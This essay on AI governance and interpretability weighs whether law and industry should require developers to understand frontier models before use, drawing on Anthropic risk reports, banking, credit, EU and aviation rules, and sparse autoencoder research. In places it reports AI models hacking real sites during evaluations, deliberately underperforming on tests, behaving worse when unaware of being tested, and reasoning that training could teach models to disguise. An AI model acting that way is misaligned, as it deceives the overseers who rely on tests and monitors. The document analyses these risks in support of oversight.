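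Claim 5 has a different weakness, because Anthropic's monitors rely mostly on what models write and do. Anthropic tries to keep written reasoning out of the reward so that training does not teach models to disguise it. But it found that the reasoning had leaked into the reward in an estimated 5.1 per cent of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Mythos 5. The company believes the leak made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

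Anthropic's record of noticing problems is also mixed. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real sites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which it began because of events at OpenAI.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low". The rating may well be right, since the models still seem to lack some of the abilities a successful plot would require. But an argument that depends on those missing abilities will get weaker as models improve, and the internal evidence is not yet strong enough to replace it.

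### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the same problem affects AI governance in general. Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, compiled an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the model access needed to verify its safety claims with the access independent evaluators normally get.

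One paper ranks evaluators' access on five levels. At the lowest, they see only a model's behaviour. Above that they see documents about it, then some of its internals, then all of them, and at the highest level a government has evaluators embedded in the company. The "audit gap" is how far evaluators' actual access falls below the level a rule assumes. Each of the seven cases the paper examined most closely had a gap for at least one claim. But the paper checked only four of its 21 entries against the primary legal text, and deciding what level a rule assumes takes some interpretation, so the count is less persuasive than the argument behind it.

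That argument depends on what a developer is trying to show. Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural evidence is enough to show that a model has an ability or to put bounds on its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or is not deceptive, for the reason Hubinger gave about alignment. They also say that interpretability is too immature to provide the missing evidence on its own.

One proposal would add three kinds of internal evidence to the existing voluntary testing before release. Suppose a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.

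The developer would supply a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt is a request of this kind. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, which means at least a 95% chance of scoring a randomly chosen request of this kind higher than a randomly chosen prompt of any other kind. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

A probe finds only a correlation, so the developer would also use activation patching, replacing some of the model's activations to see whether the output changes, as in the swap of Texas for California. Researchers would identify the components that produce refusals, and disabling them would have to reduce the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.

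Finally, the developer would compare the model before and after safety training. If the probe's signal or the refusal circuit appeared only during that training, this would be evidence that the training produced it.

An outside evaluator would repeat all three analyses in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret. The evaluator would have a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single high-end chip, and would publish the outcome even if the results did not replicate.

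Three sources of evidence that fail in different ways are better than one, and independent minimum scores would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient standard. But the pilot would not test the claims that most concern Seth and Sankarapu, such as "this model has no hidden objective". An evaluator can check refusals against prompts with known answers, but no such prompts exist for that claim. The refusal example is better suited to testing whether the tools work.

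Even an accurate deception probe could create a lot of review work. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in realistic tests, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Anthropic's staff manually review about 50 flagged sequences of model activity a week. At that rate, reviewing the false alarms would take nearly four years, unless another filter removed most of them first.

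Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible in secure environments for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that full patching remains an aspiration above about 405 billion. Evaluators could therefore collect this evidence most easily for smaller models, which need it least. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. Someone who holds the graduated view could instead ask the developer to narrow the model's uses.

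### A scale by tier and stage

The table illustrates how a regulator might turn the graduated view into a rule. No company or government has adopted it. Each cell gives the main evidence the developer would need, in addition to everything above and to the left.

| What the model can do | Small internal trial | Internal use at scale | Public release | Autonomy with little supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
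| **Tier 1:** little that could cause serious harm | Ordinary testing | Basic capability tests | Tests for misuse | Trials on the actual task, with limited permissions |
| **Tier 2:** help a novice cause mass harm, but not evade monitoring | Dangerous-capability tests and access controls | Logs and monitoring | Evidence that safeguards withstand determined attacks | Monitors that have caught deliberately planted misbehaviour |
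| **Tier 3:** plausibly sabotage work without anyone noticing | Internal checks for evaluation awareness | Probes and patching results that support each main safety claim | Outside reproduction of those results, and a blind audit for planted faults | Internal monitoring that still works when the model tries to evade it |
| **Tier 4:** do most of its developer's research | Outside reproduction and a blind audit before first use | An account of the model's aims that correctly predicts its behaviour in new situations | Outside confirmation of that account | Strong evidence that no dangerous aim is missing from the account |

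Tiers 1 and 2 mostly require behavioural evidence. A Tier 1 model that summarises emails could go on sale even if nobody knew how it worked, and so could a Tier 2 model with good safeguards. Internal evidence becomes compulsory in Tier 3, where a model's behaviour might mislead its testers. Nobody can yet meet the Tier 4 requirements for use beyond a small trial, so in practice the rule would prohibit such use until research made it possible to meet them.

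Publishing a model's weights would need its own, stricter requirements, because it cannot be undone. A reasonable starting point would be to require the evidence set for the next capability tier up.

The scale has a clear advantage over a single standard because it requires the most understanding where ignorance is most dangerous. But much now depends on the choice of tier, and the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 is the hardest to draw. Someone who accepts Claim 1 of Anthropic's Risk Report would put Mythos 5 in Tier 2, while someone who doubts it would choose Tier 3. Whether to look inside the model would then depend on a judgement, based on its behaviour, about whether it can hide things. A cautious regulator could avoid this by using Tier 3 whenever the developer cannot rule out this ability.

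### Who measures capability

*When can we trust model evaluations?* revisits Hubinger's assumption that behavioural tests are good enough for measuring capability. A model might deliberately do badly on these tests, so evaluators may need to train it to perform a dangerous task as well as it can before they measure it. This training makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, but it requires access that outside evaluators may not have.

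Honest measurements can also conflict. Anthropic's internal-only "Model 2" was 1.5 points ahead on the company's general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. It correctly diagnosed 62.8 per cent of difficult problems drawn from Anthropic's own past research, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The company thought a score of about 85 per cent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. A developer wanting to stay below a threshold could emphasise the index, while a critic could emphasise the research problems.

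The developer can also move the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new definition. The company may have good reasons for the change, since almost any useful model helps a little with almost any technical task, but it was judging its own models by a standard it had just revised. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that a policy depends on trust if it is built on "strong arguments" and the company can rewrite it at any time.

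Outside review would help. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to request it since April 2026 but did not request it for the August report.

### When capability jumps past a tier

A scale works best if developers can tell when a model is approaching the next tier. The first version of Anthropic's policy therefore included a safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, between a model's tested abilities and the next threshold. The company replaced this with more general requirements in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to choose a precise margin. That description is fair, but uncertainty about where a threshold lies is normally a reason for a larger margin.

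Mythos Preview then arrived several months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's capability index. The company published a separate analysis, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on 7 April and delayed general release. Restricting access gives researchers time to gather the evidence for the higher tier. It works only if the developer notices the jump in capability before the model is widely used, and if the limited release is itself safe.

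A policy can also handle a jump in capability by letting an expectation trigger a threshold, which is better than waiting for a measurement that may come too late. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated research if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI to double the rate of progress. In August the company said it had not crossed the threshold. On 10 November 2026 it said in an amended securities filing that it had, because of what it expected from future models. A Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold must have an outside review if its redactions leave out important information, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to pause its use of the model until the review is complete.

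### Whether internal use escapes the rule

A rule that applied only from public release would not cover Model 2, because Anthropic did not plan to release it. Version 3.4 covers internal models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic has up to 30 days to publish its analysis after it determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. By then the model may have written a lot of code and helped to train its successor.

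Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally. It first used Model 2 in places with better controls, much as the table's small trial would require. However, the internal review is much shorter than the main one, consists mostly of discussions among senior staff and others involved, and relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review might belong before widespread internal use, since that may be the most dangerous stage. This seems right for a model that could sabotage safety research, because it would have more opportunity to do so inside the company than as a public chatbot.

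Outsiders have begun to examine AI use inside the companies that develop it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from internal AI agents, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

Requirements based on stage of use also depend on developers applying the word "internal" correctly. For almost a year, Anthropic ran an outside contractor's traffic without its biological-weapons filters because the traffic was flagged "internal use". The traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A regulator could reduce this problem by defining the stage by who can reach the model and what it can do there, rather than by the developer's label.

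## What existing law requires by way of explanation and sound design

No government has adopted a scale like this, but several already make companies justify or explain the models they use. Such rules cover banks, lenders, drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and, since 2025, some frontier developers. None of the main US and EU rules requires developers to understand a frontier model mechanistically before releasing it. US lending law comes closest to a bar on use, because a lender breaks the law if it cannot give its true reasons for refusing someone credit, whatever kind of model it used.

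### Conceptual soundness in banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the standard text on models in US banking for 15 years. In it, the agencies asked banks to monitor their models, compare the outputs with actual outcomes, and check each model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, theory and assumptions suit its purpose. Someone reviewing a model of mortgage defaults, for example, would ask why its builders chose those variables and whether research supports the assumed link between unemployment and default.

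This check matters because good results can mislead. A model built while house prices were rising may predict defaults well for years and then fail when prices fall. A reviewer who knows that the model assumes rising prices can see the problem in advance. Hubinger makes a similar argument for looking inside AI models, though nobody chose a language model's mechanisms the way people chose the assumptions that a bank's reviewer studies.

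On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps conceptual soundness but is more flexible about how to show it. The agencies suggest that evaluating the underlying theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or a comparison with another model may be more practical for others. A bank could therefore approve an opaque credit-scoring network largely because its results held up against those of a simpler model. The agencies do not define interpretability measures, but scores for how much each input contributed would presumably count, and those reveal little about a model's mechanisms.

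Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If they have an urgent business need, they may use it before validation, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. Bank regulators expect a bank to understand any model it buys, even if the seller withholds the code and data.

A bank that rents a frontier model would find this test difficult, but does not have to pass it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

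In April the OCC promised, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a request for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that by September federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

The OCC has since partly filled the gap. On 4 November its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners assess banks' use of AI. The framework covers ordinary generative and agentic systems. Its name follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence.

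The OCC (2026) suggests in its framework that banks need stronger controls where a failure would do more damage. For example, it says a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one factor a bank could consider, along with how easily it can reverse a decision. The framework sets no enforceable standards. An examiner might ask a bank that cannot explain its frontier model about human approval or the model's permissions, but no rule obliges the bank to stop using the model.

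### One refused loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a US lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Citing only a low score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

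Suppose a woman applies for a $15,000 loan. The bank's opaque model uses her application and a year of her bank transactions to estimate that she has a 14 per cent chance of defaulting. The bank lends only when the estimate is below 10 per cent. Her card balances are close to their limits, she started her job four months ago, and she has recently applied for five other loans.

To find its reasons, the bank changes one fact at a time and runs the model again. Her estimated risk falls to 11 per cent with fewer recent applications, and only to 13 per cent with either lower card balances or a longer time in her job. The bank concludes that the recent applications mattered most. But when a tester changes the balances and the job together, the estimate falls to 5 per cent. Either high balances or a short time in the job is enough to raise the estimate sharply, so changing one makes little difference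 while the other remains, and testing them separately made the two most important factors look minor.

The bank can deal with this by listing all three reasons, since the official commentary on Regulation B discourages only lists of more than four. The transactions are harder to deal with. If the tester replaces the name of the applicant's employer, a nightclub, with that of a dental practice, and the estimate drops from 14 to 8 per cent, then her workplace was a principal reason for the refusal. A letter that mentioned only her debts would be false. The bank would discover this only if somebody thought of trying that replacement. If she made 2,000 transactions during the year, the bank would have nearly two million pairs to test for combined effects like the one between her balances and her job.

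The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, used to give lenders specific advice about such cases. In a May 2022 statement, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must explain refusals even when they use complex algorithms, and its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) set out the legal reasoning. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that a lender had no excuse even if its model was too opaque for the lender to identify the reasons. The circular also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so a lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, a check that the bank's first round of tests would have failed.

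Many lenders send applicants a checklist of common reasons for denying credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) said that a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the list if the true one was missing. For instance, if a lender's model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be the wrong reason to give.

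Neither circular is in force. The CFPB (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the Bureau as saying that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

The circulars interpreted the Act and Regulation B, and withdrawing them did not repeal either. The Bureau is now less likely to bring a case about an opaque model, but the applicant can still sue for her losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A court would have to decide whether the bank's reasons were specific and accurate without the Bureau's interpretation to rely on. The OCC also accepts in its November framework that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, as Morrison Foerster notes.

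If the bank cannot identify its true reasons, it can use a simpler model or ask a loan officer to decide on grounds the officer can state. Having an officer decide does not help if the officer just adopts the model's answer, because the true reasons are still inside the model. The duty to give reasons would not prevent the bank from using the same model to answer customers' questions.

### Europe's right to an explanation

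In the EU, a similar applicant can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. The company normally has a month to answer a request, and fines for violating this right can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

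Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this right required. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment suggested she might not be able to pay. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

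The judges said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company also could not escape its duty to explain the process by saying it was too complex. If it claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much the applicant could see.

This helps to answer Yampolskiy's objection to explanations of large models, because the Court asked only for something useful to the person affected.

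The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could tell its applicant that it would have lent to her if she had owed less and had been in her job longer. It can discover this by rerunning the model with different data, without knowing about its features or circuits. But such an explanation can be true and still leave out the nightclub. A company that cannot tell what else affected the result will also struggle to show that it has described the principles it actually applied.

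A company may try to avoid the right by having a person sign off on each decision, but this will not always work. The Court held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act covers more decisions made with human involvement, but its main duties, which concern "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and safety components of some regulated products.

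Article 13 will require the provider of such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it (the deployer) to interpret its outputs and use them properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limits and any features it has that help explain an output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs, override it and stop it.

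A provider could probably satisfy both articles without tracing any circuits in the model. A radiologist might be able to use a scan-reading system safely by knowing how often it misses tumours, which scanners it handles poorly and when to ignore it. What counts as "sufficiently" transparent depends on what the deployer needs to do, and people may reasonably disagree about how much a loan officer needs to know.

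Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

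Article 86 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* gives a person who is seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this applies even when a human helped make the decision. A deployer might comply by saying that the system estimated the applicant's risk, that an employee reviewed the estimate, and that both gave most weight to her debts. This explanation would be inaccurate if the system gave most weight to her employer.

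It is less clear whether Article 86 has any practical effect yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates, so the right should have applied since 2 August 2026.

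But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. If a high-risk system is already on the market before the rules apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet cover its existing model. Its customer would be safer relying on the GDPR, at least when the decision was automated.

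### Medicines and aircraft

As London noted, drug regulators do not insist on knowing how a medicine works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a manufacturer to provide substantial evidence, from adequate and well-controlled studies, that a drug has the claimed effect, and to test whether it is safe for the proposed use. The FDA refuses approval if the evidence is inadequate, and can withdraw approval later if new evidence warrants it. The manufacturer must also show that it can make the drug to a consistent standard.

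The label of a prescription drug must summarise what is known about the drug's mechanism or include a statement that the mechanism is unknown. The FDA therefore does not treat an unknown mechanism as a reason to refuse approval.

Russell and Amodei both compare frontier AI with aircraft, whose regulators have traditionally expected more insight into a system. For conventional software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised it. They cannot do this with a trained network, because no written requirement corresponds to an individual weight. Regulators also usually require that a failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft be expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

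The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative, which it calls learning assurance, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. An applicant first defines the conditions in which the system will work. For a camera that finds runways, these might include particular weather, lighting and distances. The applicant then shows that the training and test data cover those conditions, that the trained network works on new data, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one tested.

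EASA asks for explanations for two audiences. Engineers and accident investigators need to be able to examine why the system behaved as it did, while pilots need clear information in time to act on it. A runway detector might mark the runway on a screen and warn the pilot when fog takes the detector outside its tested conditions, but the pilot does not need to know which features it used to find the runway.

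The agency also accepts that it may be impossible to understand the "black box" well enough. Applicants can address the remaining risk with safeguards, such as an independent monitor or a conventional backup. An applicant who cannot produce enough evidence might have to give the network a smaller role. This is close to Nanda's case for several layers of defence. The important difference is that engineers know what a runway is and can check whether the system found it.

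The 2024 paper was non-binding guidance. EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025. The paper covered systems that assist people or work with them, and assumed that each model stays unchanged after approval. It gave no route to approval for a model that keeps learning in flight.

### Rules written for frontier models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider must keep technical documentation that covers the model's key design choices and assumptions, what it is designed to optimise for and the relevance of the different parameters "as applicable". This wording comes close to requiring conceptual soundness. But nobody can describe the relevance of each of many billions of weights, and "as applicable" presumably means that providers don't have to.

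Providers of the most capable models have further duties because their models may pose "systemic risks". They must evaluate the models, carry out adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also commit to sending the EU's AI Office a general safety framework and a report on each model.

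The Code includes something close to a bar on release. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. A company could decide that it knew too little about a model's internals to make that judgement, or it could base the judgement on behavioural tests and monitoring. The Code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it does not settle whether mechanistic understanding is necessary.

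Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the European Commission presents the Code as a practical way to comply, but that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only formal standards can create one, and the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write them for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

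The European Union's 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office the power to order operators of AI systems under its supervision to provide access to the systems and explanations of them. If an operator refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. Such orders may reveal what a company knows but has not disclosed, although the company cannot provide an explanation that no one has.

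California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the involvement of any outside evaluators.

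The law also covers internal deployment. A company's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to publish a required document or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But a developer that admitted it could not explain its model, described its tests honestly and followed its own framework could still release the model.

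The US government has acknowledged the problem without legislating on it. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It accepts that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that the resulting unpredictability makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, but does not propose that developers wait for the results before deploying models.

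### The duties compared

The table compares these rules with the three standards of understanding.

| Rule | Complete account | Named faults | Reasons for a single decision | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (2026) | No | Review and testing, but not for generative AI | No | No automatic penalty |
| US credit refusals | No | No | Yes, the true principal reasons | The lender breaks the law |
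| GDPR | No | No | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Fines or court action |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | No | Known risks and limits | Enough to interpret an output | From December 2027 at the earliest, the provider may not sell the system for that use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Penalties set by each country |
| US drug approval | No | Evidence of safety and benefit for a stated use | No | No approval |
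| EASA's guidance | No | Evidence that the system meets its safety requirements | Enough for pilots and investigators | No approval, or a smaller role |
| EU frontier rules and Code | No | Assessment of systemic risks | No | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
| SB 53 | No | Published assessment of catastrophic risks | No | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| AI Action Plan | No | No | No | No duty to provide any |

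No regulator requires a complete account of how a model works. The rules that require reasons apply to people who use a model to make a decision, while the rules for frontier developers concern risks. Neither set of rules includes Hubinger's sliding scale of understanding.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

Most of these duties depend on knowing what people will use a model for. A lender can list the reasons for refusing a loan because there is one applicant and one decision. EASA can ask whether the data cover the weather in which a runway detector will operate. A frontier model has no comparable list of conditions, and the same model may review a contract, write software and answer a medical question. A developer that had to prove its model suitable for each use before release would first have to predict what millions of people would ask it to do.

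US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA has not approved, but they are then responsible for judging whether it suits the patient. Regulators could similarly let developers sell a general-purpose model while making banks and hospitals responsible for how they use it. Lending law already works roughly this way. The approach works better for ordinary errors than for catastrophic misuse, because it relies on users to check that their use is appropriate, and someone trying to make a biological weapon will not do so.

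Existing law also requires explanations so that the person affected by a decision can respond to it. A refused applicant can correct a mistake in her records, pay off a debt or challenge discrimination. Explaining one answer from a frontier model would help the person who received it, but would provide little evidence of whether the model has a hidden aim that affects other answers. Someone worried about sabotage needs evidence of how the model will behave in future, which even perfect compliance with the GDPR would not provide.

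Approvals are easier to manage when the product stays the same. The FDA can link a trial to a particular substance, and EASA's approach assumes a frozen network. Frontier developers may release a new model every few weeks. They could reuse some evidence if a new version differed only slightly, but they would have to show that the changes did not affect the dangerous behaviour they had tested. The FDA already approves plans for specified future changes to AI medical devices, but a plan for a frontier model would need to cover new abilities that the developer cannot list beforehand.

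Two ideas from existing law would be easier to apply to frontier models. The Court of Justice and the CFPB's withdrawn circular both rejected complexity as an excuse. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to any claim a developer has to prove, so that a claim nobody can check would count against release. They could also copy the FDA's rule on labels and require developers to disclose which dangerous behaviours they cannot explain. That would be much less burdensome than requiring developers to understand their models, and buyers could use the information to decide where not to rely on the model.

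Disclosure would also help because present rules require the bank to give its applicant true reasons, while the developer has the weights and any tools for studying them. The AI Act already requires general-purpose model providers to give companies that build on their models enough information for a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limitations. Knowing a model's limits may help a bank decide against using it for loans, but will not show whether the word "nightclub" caused a particular refusal.

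## Whether interpretability can keep pace with capabilities

The rules now in force require much less understanding than interpretability researchers hope to achieve. Amodei's case for deploying frontier models in the meantime requires more than the rules do, because it depends on interpretability maturing soon enough to be useful on very powerful systems. Researchers have learned a great deal since 2024, but models have also grown, so they could know more every year and still understand a smaller share of the newest model.

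### The early figures

In 2024, Anthropic found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. If Amodei was right that such a model may contain a billion or more, that was at most about 3 per cent of them. However, nobody knows the true total, and the number found partly reflects how large a sparse autoencoder the researchers had the resources to train, because they set its maximum number of features before training.

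An autoencoder may also find the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts behind them.

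Even the autoencoders' copies of a model's activations had serious faults. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with an autoencoder's copy usually left the model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda agreed with the general point but warned that it is difficult to convert the drop in performance into computing power.

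In 2025, circuit tracing succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, but this does not mean they understood a quarter of the model. They chose the prompts and studied a lightweight model, so the figure is a poor guide to how much of a 2026 frontier model the same method would explain.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

By 2025 some researchers doubted that sparse autoencoders were worth the effort. A Google DeepMind team including Smith, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested autoencoders on detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights. The team chose this practical task because autoencoders ought to do well on it, and published its results in March 2025.

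Researchers trained several classifiers on a model's activations and tested them on unfamiliar cases. Some were harmful requests combined with new jailbreaks. Others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it. The researchers expected that a classifier using a few meaningful features would do well on these cases, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

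An ordinary probe that used all the activations detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, even in unfamiliar cases. A classifier that used about 20 autoencoder features fit the training examples but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe that used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one that used the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction lost some of the information about harmful intent.

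The autoencoder did help the team notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But the team may not have needed an autoencoder even for this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such patterns about as well.

These results are discouraging for one tool but encouraging for detection. A probe that took little compute could detect harmful intent even though nobody could explain how the model represented it. Researchers can therefore get better at detecting faults much faster than they can develop a complete account of the model.

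In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced the team's wider turn to "pragmatic interpretability". They were disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved, including their own, and gave several reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse engineering was still far off:

- Autoencoders made substantial errors in copying activations, and these errors showed no sign of going away.
- When researchers disable part of a model, other parts may compensate. This "self-repair" makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing.
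- Models increasingly act over many turns and use software tools, which adds to the computation that researchers have to explain.
- Models designed to be easier to interpret were still too expensive to build at frontier scale.

Some interpretability researchers now try the simplest method first. Their main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, its measured rate of misalignment rose from zero to about 8 per cent. Anthropic's researchers found the relevant pattern of activations by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, a more complex method, did no better.

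Some researchers thought the team was giving up too much. Replying to the post on the Alignment Forum, one critic argued that asking for results within ten years would steer people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the narrower objection that if researchers must always beat simpler methods on a task, only methods that score well will survive, whether or not they produce understanding.

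That objection is right about the incentives, and it matters most to people who want a complete account of how a model works before it is deployed. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time, but one of the largest teams has moved most of its effort elsewhere. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda had already said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. But the team's shift was an improvement for people who want developers to detect particular faults.

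### Goodfire's case that neurons are legible

A year later, Goodfire gave the ambitious approach new support. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counted each direction as a separate "pole". He estimated that about 90 per cent of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B had one main function and another 7 per cent or so had two related functions. He did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

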